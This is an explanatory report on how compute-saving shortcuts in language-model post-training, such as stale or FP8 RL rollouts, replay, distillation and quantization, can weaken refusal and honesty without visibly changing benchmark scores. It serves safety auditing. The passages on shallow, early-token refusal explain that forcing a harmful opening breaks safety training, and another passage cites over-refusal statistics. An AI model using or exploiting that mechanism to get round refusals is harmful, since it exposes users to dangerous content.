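# Safety regressions from compute-saving shortcuts in language model post-training

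## Where post-training saves compute and why safety losses can go unseen

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, and it will answer many dangerous requests. Post-training is everything done to the model afterwards, first training it further to make it helpful, honest and safe, and then compressing it to serve to users.

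Post-training takes a lot of compute, so developers look for ways to reduce it. A shortcut is a change to post-training that saves compute, memory or time and is not intended to change the model's behaviour. The baseline is the model the developer would have trained without the shortcut. Sometimes the model trained with the shortcut refuses fewer harmful requests than the baseline, is less honest, or gives way more easily under pressure. Any such worsening is a safety regression. Developers can miss it because the scores they watch most closely, on benchmarks of mathematics, coding or instruction following, may hardly change.

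### One model, from pretraining to serving

The Olmo 3 family is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published its data, intermediate models and running times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a training time of about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine.

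Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make each token of good example responses more probable. Olmo 3 Think 32B had about 2.25 million examples for this stage. Other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the responses, so the stage was already a form of distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher's outputs. Some developers go further and train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens. Preference training follows, and it uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to train the model to favour the better one. The Olmo team used 200,000 such pairs, with the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of its size.

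In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, called rollouts. A scorer, such as a program that checks mathematical answers or another language model acting as judge, gives each rollout a reward. Training then favours the rollouts that score above the average for their prompt. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the updated model writes the next batch. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the solutions it spent time writing.

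Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, comes last. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the quantized model fits on cheaper hardware.

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes most of the compute in post-training. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued the RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors. That took roughly 113,000 processor-hours, three times as many as all four trial runs of supervised fine-tuning combined. The proportions were similar in a much smaller project that adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese, where RL took 441 of 502 post-training GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,256 of 1,478 for the larger one (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *CantoneseLLM v2*). For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, *mSFT* (2026) estimates that supervised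 fine-tuning used about 3% of post-training compute.

In RL, generating rollouts takes most of the time. A model generates text one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole network, at a speed limited by how fast the chip can read from memory. The training step can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. Responses also differ in length, so in a simple set-up the batch isn't finished until the slowest response is. And because each update changes the model, it has to generate new rollouts repeatedly. In a typical Olmo 3 run, a step lasted 1,000 seconds, and training took 125 of them. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about five times as much compute as training at 32 billion parameters and 14 times as much at 7 billion.

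Those ratios depend heavily on response length. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts took 49% of step time with fairly short responses and 58% with longer ones. They also cite figures from other studies ranging from about 70% to over 90%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with a limit of 32,000.

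### Refusal, honesty and robustness

A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. Many studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share that draw a harmful answer. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Evaluations need to measure both refusal and over-refusal, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SafePath, a method that trains a model to open its reasoning with a phrase about safety. SafePath cut an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 2.6% on one test, but raised its over-refusal score from 5.2 to 74.8 on another.

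An honest model is truthful, meaning that it does not assert falsehoods. It also admits when it does not know something, and it does not flatter the user, for instance by dropping a correct answer because the user objects to it. A model can have some of these traits without the others. For example, it can do well on factual questions and still guess whenever it is unsure.

Robustness means maintaining all this under pressure or unusual wording. A user may insist over many turns, frame a request as fiction, or use a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

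### The five shortcuts

The table lists the main ways to save compute, each aimed at one of the uses of compute described above. Its last column gives effects that are plausible given how each method works, which is weaker evidence than a measured loss.

| Shortcut | What it saves | What changes in the data or weights | Behaviour that might suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing old rollouts in RL | Generation time | The model trains on responses from its earlier versions | Refusal, where old and new versions answer differently |
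| Regenerating only part of a dataset | Generation and grading of new responses | Fresh responses sit beside ones from older or other models | Consistent refusal; admitting ignorance, since the old responses reflect what another model knew |
| Ending RL early or capping response length | Training steps and the longest rollouts | The weights stop short of where the full run would have taken them | Whatever improves late in training; careful reasoning about borderline requests |
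| Distilling a larger or stronger model | Much of the student's own RL | The student imitates the teacher on the prompts the developer chose | Refusal on kinds of prompt missing from that set; honesty about the student's own limits |
| Quantizing the finished model | Memory and serving cost | Each weight moves to a nearby value on a coarser scale | Refusals made by a narrow margin; robustness to jailbreaks |

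Some of these savings seem to have little effect on headline benchmark scores. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that small models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) made around 80% of their final gain in score during the first pass through a set of mathematics problems. A developer who looked only at those scores would have good reason to stop training early.

Reusing old responses, whether in RL or in a partly regenerated dataset, means training on off-policy data. A response is on-policy if the current version of the model generated it, and off-policy otherwise. Staleness is the number of training updates between the version that generated a response and the version being trained on it. The effect of staleness depends on how much the model has changed between those versions, which is usually measured by KL divergence. For two models P and Q, the KL divergence is the sum, over all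 possible responses, of P's probability for the response times the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's.

Take a harmful prompt with only two possible responses. The current model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. An older version refused with probability 0.6 and complied with probability 0.4. The KL divergence of the current model from the older one is then

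0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23.

Identical models would have a KL divergence of zero. Swapping the two models gives 0.31, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without its direction. About 40 of every 100 saved responses from the older version comply, compared with 10 of every 100 from the current model. A training algorithm can correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. The weights here are 0.25 for compliance and 1.5 for refusal, which restore the balance of 10 to 90. The correction needs accurate probabilities, and it cannot supply a kind of response that the older version never wrote. Averaging over prompts can also hide the gap. If this prompt is one in a hundred and the two versions agree exactly on the other 99, the mean KL divergence is about 0.002.

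### Why a headline benchmark can stay flat

Safety is a small part of what a model trains on. In the data for Olmo 3 Think 32B, safety prompts make up about 3.8% of the supervised fine-tuning examples and 5.9% of the preference pairs. The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Developers also give safety little space in the results they publicize. The table of headline results for Olmo 3 lists 16 benchmarks and no safety score, though a fuller table later on includes one. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the technical reports for a range of models and found no safety evaluation in those for Qwen3, DeepScaleR and s1.

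Even when a test set includes harmful prompts, the average score can hide a large drop in refusals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test prompts are harmful. The full-compute version of a model handles 80% of the ordinary prompts correctly and refuses 95 of the harmful ones, for an overall score of 80.15%. The compute-saving version does equally well on the ordinary prompts but refuses only 55 of the harmful ones, for a score of 79.75%. Refusals have fallen by 40 percentage points, but the average has fallen by only 0.4. If the compute-saving version got 50 more ordinary prompts right, its average would be higher than the full-compute version's. A drop of 0.4 points would also be hard to distinguish from chance. Ettinger and colleagues ran their evaluations three times per model and found typical standard deviations of 0.9 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 1.5 on GPQA, a set of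 hard science questions.

Dilution is a reporting problem that a separate safety score would fix. There is also reason to expect refusal to break while other abilities hold, because refusal depends largely on the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions and found that 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the same model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but this fell to 2.1% when they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even a model without safety training mostly continues to refuse once its reply has begun as a refusal.

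The same team then measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base version at each token of harmful answers. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how a reply starts. When the researchers forced the safety-trained models to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Their explanation is that a model which always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening during RL, so the scorer has no chance to penalise what would follow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a second cause, which is that the later words of a refusal are so predictable from its opening that they provide little training signal.

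A solution to a mathematics problem runs over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a reasoning model can often correct a mistake along the way, but a refusal may depend on one early choice. If a shortcut lowered the probability of a refusing first token on harmful prompts from 0.9 to 0.6 and changed nothing else, it would lower the refusal rate by 30 percentage points without affecting mathematics performance.

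The original experiments on early-token refusal used small models that are now old. Yang and colleagues have since found similar evidence in distilled reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, whose internal signal for refusal drops at the first generated token. Forcing a single safety-related token there, such as "Safety", cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats the concentration of refusal in early tokens as an established property of current models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is more careful and finds the evidence compatible with shallow safety training "in selected models and settings". The pattern is also not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used safety training in graded stages and raised the suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on a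 logarithmic scale. An auditor should treat early-token refusal as a likely weak point and check it in the model being audited.

A small change to a model's weights can make it much less safe while only slightly reducing its general accuracy. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report this for one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its weights stored at 4-bit precision. Its average accuracy over 11 general tasks fell from 67.8% to 65.3%, while the share of harmful HarmBench requests it complied with nearly doubled, from 10.7% to 21.0%. They conjecture that safety training makes small, targeted adjustments that leave a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, so a slight shift in the weights can push the model across it.

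### Choosing the baseline

Showing that a shortcut made a model less safe requires comparing the model with a version trained without the shortcut. Many published studies compare it with an earlier model instead. Kini and colleagues, for example, compared reasoning models with the corresponding instruction-tuned chat models. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, and in the distilled models they tested a safety score fell from 80% to 20%. This is strong evidence that turning a chat model into a reasoning model can damage its safety. But a version trained without the shortcut would also have been a reasoning model, trained with its own RL, and that training might have done some of the same damage. The comparison therefore can't show how much safety was lost by using distillation instead. The comparison by Yang and colleagues has the same limitation, and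 their 7-billion-parameter distilled model was also built from a mathematics-specialised Qwen model, while its comparison model is the general-purpose one.

Whether a shortened run looks safer or less safe can depend on the baseline. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 65.3 on the team's safety evaluation after preference training, 68.8 after 750 steps of RL, and 83.6 after 2,300 steps. The 750-step version is therefore 3.5 points safer than the model before RL but 14.8 points less safe than the longer run, which is the right baseline for deciding whether to stop at 750 steps. Between 750 and 2,300 steps, the score on the MATH benchmark only went from 96.1 to 96.2, although some other scores, notably in instruction following, rose substantially. The accompanying discussion of the longer run describes most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as "largely unchanged" and singles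 out only a drop in a chat score. This is a single run, and its RL data had no safety category, so the cause of the late safety improvement is unclear.

For quantization, the right baseline is always available because the developer starts from the full-precision model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) used that baseline in an audit where several compressed models kept their text quality while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. With the other shortcuts, a version trained without the shortcut often does not exist, because the purpose was to avoid using that much compute. A developer can then train both versions at a smaller scale and test statistically whether they differ by more than chance. The Olmo team did something close to this when it moved to faster RL software. It trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the old system in about 15 days and again on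 the new one in six, and reported similar performance. A safety comparison needs the same kind of pair, with refusal, honesty and robustness scored separately in both models.

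## Reinforcement learning on stale or low-precision samples

To spend less time on rollouts, developers keep the generating processors busy, train on each rollout more than once, or generate with lower-precision arithmetic. All three methods give the trainer, the program that updates the weights, off-policy samples. Engineers have studied how this affects mathematical accuracy and training stability, but its effect on refusal and honesty is much less clear.

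### How rollouts become stale

In synchronous RL, the generating processors load the current weights, write a batch of responses and then wait while the trainer updates the weights. The trainer then waits for the slowest response in the next batch. Asynchronous RL removes both waits. One group of processors writes responses continuously and adds each finished one to a pool. The trainer takes a batch from the pool whenever it is ready, updates the weights, and periodically sends the new weights to the generators. By the time a response reaches the trainer, the trainer has usually updated the model several times since the weights that produced it.

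In 2024, Noukhovitch and colleagues showed that generation and learning could run separately in this way in RL from human feedback. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the 2025 system AReaL made the whole loop asynchronous and adapted the training algorithm to stale samples. The set-up is now common. For example, *s³* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating models, keeps generating rollouts during updates and accepts those up to four updates old.

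Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* that a rollout can become stale both while it is being generated and while it waits to be used for training. Suppose the generators write a response with version 100 of the weights, the trainer has reached version 103 when they finish, and it uses the response at version 108. The response fell three updates behind during generation and another five while waiting. In their runs with Qwen3-8B, generation outpaced training, so finished responses accumulated and became more stale without speeding up the trainer, which was already fully occupied. Their method, which discards some of the surplus, matched synchronous RL on six mathematics benchmarks with 47.1% less GPU time.

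A replay buffer stores rollouts after their first use, along with their rewards and original probabilities. The trainer mixes some of them into later batches, so part of each such batch is stale by design.

### Low-precision rollouts with current weights

Samples can be off-policy even when the weights are up to date. Most RL systems run two programs on the same weights, an inference engine that generates samples quickly and a trainer that computes updates. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This difference, known as the training-inference mismatch, grows when the engine generates in FP8, an 8-bit number format, while the trainer uses 16 bits.

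*FP8-RL* (2026) reports that 8-bit generation was 10–20% faster for dense models, which use all their weights on every token, and 30–50% faster for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. *Jet-RL* (2026) puts the ideal speedup at a factor of two. The whole run speeds up by less. If generation takes 70% of a training step, making it 20% faster shortens the step by about 12%.

Rounding differences between the inference engine and the trainer can ruin a run even when nobody has deliberately lowered the precision. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM, a standard engine. The two runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems and differed only in the engine that generated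 the rollouts. With vLLM, the reward on held-out problems rose to 0.293 by about step 280 and then fell to 0.067. With VeXact, it reached 0.534.

### The importance ratio and the clipped objective

Three probabilities matter for each token in a rollout. Call q_old the probability the inference engine gave the token when it wrote it, p_old the probability the trainer computes with those same weights, and p_new the probability the trainer computes with the current weights. The importance ratio compares the current model with the one that wrote the token, and it splits into two factors:

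p_new / q_old = (p_new / p_old) × (p_old / q_old)

The first factor measures how far the weights have moved, and the second measures the mismatch between the two programs. The second factor stays close to 1 with a stale 16-bit sampler, and the first equals 1 with an FP8 sampler that has the current weights.

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which weights each rollout by how its reward compares with the others for the same prompt. Call that weight A and the first factor r. For each token, the trainer tries to increase

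min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Take a correct solution with A = +0.75. Raising the probability of one of its tokens increases the objective until r reaches 1.2, where the value is 0.9. Above that the objective is flat and the token has no further effect on the update. For a wrong solution with A = −0.25, lowering a token's probability stops paying once r falls to 0.8. To correct for the mismatch as well, developers multiply the expression by the second factor, as Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*, set out.

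Clipping does not limit the objective when a token in a wrong solution has become more probable since the rollout, which puts r above 1. This matters most for rare tokens, because a small increase in probability can produce a large ratio. An increase of 0.03 gives a ratio of 1.04 for a token that started at 0.77, but 2.5 for one that started at 0.02. Gu and colleagues found that low-precision models tend to produce repetitive, garbled tokens late in long responses, mostly in responses that fail. These tokens have low probabilities and therefore extreme ratios, so a few of them can dominate an update.

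Small differences also compound. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio for a whole response is the product of the token ratios. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the product is 1.02^500, or about 20,000. That is a worst case, with every difference in the same direction. If the differences were randomly up or down with equal probability, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. Real runs can come closer to the worst case. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports an FP8 mismatch of about 0.02 per token on a natural-log scale, equivalent to a ratio of 1.02. Over long responses it summed to 8.9, a factor of about 7,300.

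Most algorithms avoid such numbers by applying the ratio to one token at a time. This does not account for the text before the token, or the text after it that earned the reward, which also came from a different model. *COPC* (2026) uses the term "advantage staleness" for one result, in which a token can have the right ratio while its estimated value still depends on how an older model would have continued.

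### What truncating or masking the ratio gives up

An exact ratio would correct the average update, but a few very large ratios can dominate a batch. Developers therefore truncate the ratio, often at 2, or mask (ignore) tokens whose ratios fall outside a chosen range.

Capping and masking large importance ratios both underweight responses that the current model is much more likely to produce than the old one was. If an old version refused a harmful prompt 10% of the time and the current version refuses it 50% of the time, each saved refusal should get a weight of 5 and each saved compliance a weight of 0.56. With a cap of 2, the refusals get only 40% of the weight they should have. If the trainer instead masks samples with ratios above 2, the refusals get no weight.

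Mismatch between the trainer and the sampler also has a cumulative effect, which *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls drift. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the updates towards different tokens cancel on average as long as the trainer and the sampler assign the same probabilities. Otherwise the updates don't cancel, and the trainer moves towards the sampler's probabilities. The trainer would settle if the sampler were a fixed model, but the sampler is a distorted copy that regularly receives the trainer's new weights, so each round adds to the distortion of the last. Comparing each rollout's reward with the average for its prompt reduces drift without eliminating it. An exact importance ratio eliminates it, but truncation and masking bring part of it back.

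Their alternative, score centering, computes the average update that the sampler's probabilities would produce at each token and subtracts it. It needs only the sampler's 128 most probable tokens at each position and added less than 1% to running time. *s³* masks extreme ratios and uses score centering to remove the drift that masking causes.

### How much staleness training tolerates

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on the MATH problems with rollouts 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old and kept everything else the same. The run with fresh rollouts was stable. Reward and accuracy collapsed around step 220 with rollouts 8 updates old, around step 150 with rollouts 16 updates old, and around step 130 with rollouts 32 updates old. None of these three runs recovered.

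The proposed explanation is that stale rollouts make successive updates point in similar directions, so errors build up instead of averaging out. GAC shrinks the part of each update that repeats the previous one. At a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks with GAC, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training and 48.0% for standard GRPO on the same stale rollouts. Results for three smaller models were similar.

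Staleness depends on the size of the updates as well as their number, because larger updates move the model further. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that varied both the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the synchronization interval, the number of updates before the generators receive new weights. The models were 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, trained on MATH with no correction for staleness beyond standard clipping. Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the learning rate and the synchronization interval.

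The largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the interval. A run with an interval of 8 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, was stable. Doubling the interval to 16 at the same learning rate raised the product to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the run collapsed after 160 updates. Halving the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ made it stable again. At an interval of 32, even 10⁻⁷ was too high, but the 3-billion-parameter model trained for about 1,400 updates at 8 × 10⁻⁸ without collapsing.

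A lower learning rate can also postpone the collapse rather than prevent it. In the Llama runs that failed, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The run with an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ lasted 320 updates, so a 300-update trial would have ended before the collapse. For Qwen3-8B this product was twice as large, so a developer would have to measure it for each model. Song and colleagues mostly used one random seed per setting. The interval is also larger than the average age of the rollouts. With an interval of 8, rollouts are between 0 and 7 updates old, and 3.5 on average, which is much fresher than in the GAC experiment, where they were always 8 updates old.

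Staleness can slow learning without causing a collapse. When Li, Ling and colleagues limited the age of rollouts for Qwen3-8B, looser limits slowed early progress, and a limit of 8 slowed it most. Qwen3-8B also learned more slowly at the lower, stable learning rate than at the higher rates that eventually failed, so the extra updates it needs take up some of the time saved by asynchrony.

Other algorithms tolerate more staleness. *COPC* corrects both the token ratios and the estimates of how good each token was. Its gains persisted at a staleness of 64, and it ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. The staleness limit depends on the algorithm, the learning rate and the length of the run.

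### Stale and FP8 samplers compared

In an October 2026 study, Li, Zhou and Lan tested both kinds of mismatch in the same set-up. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and repeated each run three times. The stale sampler kept its initial weights throughout, which is harsher than normal practice. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after on-policy training. The table gives the percentage solved after 40 steps with off-policy samples.

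| Correction | FP8 sampler | Stale sampler | FP8 and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Truncated ratio and score centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Score centering fully corrected the error from FP8 but did badly with stale weights. Li, Zhou and Lan argue that subtracting the average effect of the FP8 error works because that error stays about the same size throughout training. They say staleness grows with the model's updates, and the bias it leaves makes the next update worse. The test had only 64 puzzles, with eight attempts at each, so differences of a few points mean little.

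They also measured how far each model had moved from the on-policy one. Their unit was the KL divergence between two separate on-policy runs, which shows how much models differ by chance. Uncorrected FP8 training ended 12.7 units away. With stale samples, the truncated ratio with score centering ended only 2.1 units away, but that model solved 32.0% of the puzzles, compared with 46.5% for the on-policy model. A small average KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that two models behave alike, even on the task they trained on.

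Larger experiments have given conflicting results on how risky FP8 rollouts are. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with an FP8 sampler for 800 steps, and training was stable without correction. When they also stored the sampler's memory of the preceding text in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. *FP8-RL* concludes that importance-ratio correction is essential for matching 16-bit accuracy. Using the same model, Gu and colleagues averaged 45.7 on mathematics with low-precision rollouts and 52.1 with 16-bit rollouts. Running the trainer's forward pass at the same low precision as the rollouts raised the score to 51.2, and the run was still 1.3 times as fast as 16-bit training.

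Marek and Ryabinin suggest that drift explains the disagreement over FP8. A mild mismatch takes many steps to do visible damage, so short runs look safe. If they are right, a short trial is weak evidence of how a long run will go.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that, because of this mismatch, an update can improve the model as the trainer computes it but make it worse in the inference engine, where users interact with it. Their method checks for this after each update and rolls back the updates that fail. Safety tests should likewise use the engine and precision that will serve users.

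### When replay helps and when it harms

Replaying old rollouts can raise accuracy if they are chosen selectively. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics for 200 steps. They kept every fresh rollout, added half as many old ones, and deleted any more than ten updates old. They preferred old rollouts whose reward differed most from the others for the same prompt, such as the one correct solution among eight. The average score on five benchmarks rose by 0.61 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.60 at 1.7 billion and 1.66 at 4 billion.

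Two simpler versions of replay did worse. They drew the whole batch from a single pool of fresh and old rollouts, so old rollouts could displace fresh ones. At 4 billion parameters, they scored 0.83 and 1.82 points below training without replay. At 1.7 billion parameters, raising the age limit on rollouts from 10 to 60 updates lowered the average score from 16.58 to 15.28 and the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts from 32.35% to 26.66%.

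These effects are small. Across three seeds, the 4-billion-parameter model's score with selective replay had a standard deviation of 2.25 points, which is larger than the gain. A single run at 8 billion parameters showed no gain.

Before reusing a group of stored responses, Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, recompute its token probabilities with the current model and reject the group if these have changed too much. They do not select by age, and they too keep all the fresh rollouts. The method beat simple replay in mathematics, but on search tasks with tools it averaged 0.3577 against 0.3548 for simple replay, a difference they describe as within noise.

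In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, replay also made correct responses longer relative to incorrect ones, by 23% to 34% depending on model size. They suspect that replay reinforces rare solutions to hard problems, which tend to be long. A shortcut that changes response length this much could also change other behavior that accuracy scores don't measure.

### Stale rollouts in on-policy distillation

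In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the responses, as in RL, and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for the tokens at each position. This gives the student a much more detailed signal than one reward per response. Generation is again the slow part, so developers run this loop asynchronously too. Asynchronous pipelines have reached 1.6 to 3.8 times the speed of synchronous ones at comparable accuracy.

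In distillation, the effect of staleness depends on whether training minimizes forward or reverse KL divergence. Forward KL weights each possible token by the teacher's probability. The teacher doesn't change, so those weights stay correct, and only the text before the token is stale. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, which is out of date by the time the trainer uses it. The simplest remedy is to recompute the reverse KL with the current student just before the update. In experiments, the corrections developed for asynchronous RL did no better than this.

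Recomputing requires the teacher's probabilities, but storing them for a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens at every position takes too much space, so pipelines keep them for only a small selection of tokens. If the current student now assigns high probability to a token outside that selection, the teacher's probability for that token is missing from the stored data.

### What this could mean for refusal and honesty

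On a favourable reading, engineers already know how to handle moderately stale samples. With a limit on sample age, a suitable learning rate and a good correction, asynchronous training often matches synchronous training on reward and accuracy, and so does training on samples generated at 8-bit precision.

The results can be read less favourably because these experiments mostly measured reward and accuracy, on tasks in mathematics, number puzzles, logic, code, search and problems with images. A brief search of preprints found no study that directly tested refusal, honesty or sycophancy (flattering the user or giving in to them) after training on stale or low-precision rollouts. The search was too narrow to rule such studies out, but this section has no measurements to show whether safety regressed.

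The following is inferred from how the methods work. As with KL divergence, a batch average can hide a problem with rare safety prompts. Effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio, estimates what fraction of the data is still informative after weighting. In the earlier example, where refusals of a harmful prompt rose from 10% to 50%, it is 0.36 for the saved responses. If that prompt is one in a hundred and the others haven't changed, it is 0.98 for the whole batch, so the log shows no sign of a problem.

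Filtering by age could also remove some safety prompts more often than others. Li, Ling and colleagues warn that rejecting the oldest rollouts may discard the harder problems, because more model updates happen while a long response is being generated. If a reasoning model thinks at length about borderline requests, the filter would discard those responses too, while keeping quick refusals of obvious cases.

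Drift may matter more for models that reason before deciding whether to refuse than for models that refuse in their first few words. The weights GRPO gives to a prompt's rollouts average to zero, so drift should largely cancel at the first token. After several paragraphs of reasoning, some lines of thought have a higher expected reward than others, so drift no longer cancels.

Selective replay could strengthen or weaken safe behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful prompt seven times out of eight, replay will repeatedly penalise the one harmful answer because it stands out, which should strengthen refusal. On a factual question, the one correct answer among eight may be a lucky guess, and replaying it would reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

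There are also reasons to expect little harm. Large ratios seem to be rare when rollouts are not too old. In the replay experiments, the trainer clipped fewer than 1% of the ratios even with an age limit of 60 updates. When the RL data contain no safety prompts, as with Olmo 3, there are no stale refusals to learn from. The remaining risk is that stale mathematics rollouts could change refusal indirectly, by moving the weights further than fresh rollouts would.

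### Choosing settings and reading the logs

A developer should set the staleness limit and the learning rate together. If the interval between weight deliveries doubles, halving the learning rate is a sensible first guess, which the developer should then confirm with a run of the intended length. An auditor should ask for the distribution of rollout ages as well as the limit, because under a limit of eight updates, most rollouts could be one update old or seven.

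The correction should fit the source of the mismatch. Score centering suits low-precision rollouts, but for stale ones it works better combined with a truncated importance ratio. The clipped ratio's reference model also matters. When Li, Zhou and Lan used the trainer's weights from just before each batch instead of the weights that generated the rollouts, clipping could not limit staleness and the model solved none of the test puzzles.

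A cautious developer can avoid the shortcut for safety prompts. The generators can answer those prompts at 16 bits right after receiving new weights, and the trainer can use the responses first and keep them out of the replay buffer. If safety prompts are 5% of the rollouts and FP8 makes generation 20% faster, answering them at 16 bits adds about 1% to generation time. No experiment has shown that this protects refusal, but it removes the most direct way for stale samples to affect refusal.

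Several measurements in a training log can warn of trouble, though each has missed it or come late in some runs.

| Warning sign | When it appeared | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Successive updates point the same way | From step 80 in a run that collapsed at step 150 (Xu and colleagues) | Near the stability limit, it rose only just before collapse (Song and colleagues) |
| Effective sample size falls below one half | At step 11 on Qwen3-1.7B, when the model began to move away from on-policy training (Li, Zhou and Lan) | A batch average can hide a few badly affected prompts |
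| KL divergence from the old model rises | During a slow decline in reward, when the trainer used the engine's recorded probabilities (VeXact experiments) | It stayed flat for 700 steps of falling reward when the trainer recomputed them |
| More clipping of replayed rollouts than fresh ones | As the age limit rose and accuracy fell (Yoo and colleagues) | It stayed below 1% throughout |

These measurements all track the general health of training. To catch a change in refusal, the developer has to log each measurement separately for safety prompts and test saved versions of the model throughout training on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. Two synchronous runs with different random seeds, tested on the same requests, would show how much refusal varies by chance.

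## Reusing old responses and regenerating only some of them

RL rollouts are usually only a few updates old when the trainer uses them. The responses in a fine-tuning or preference dataset can be much older, because a developer may reuse its previous model's training set or take responses from someone else's dataset. Writing and grading a few million new responses is expensive, so a cheaper compromise is to regenerate some and keep the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning has no importance ratio, so a saved response gets full weight even if the current model would be very unlikely to write it.

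### Fine-tuning on saved responses compared with RL

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) measured what models lose when they learn from such responses. They taught each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B) a new task, which was IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) or the Countdown number puzzle. The gain is the rise in accuracy on that task. The drop is the average fall on five others: the two remaining tasks, the MATH problems, and two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

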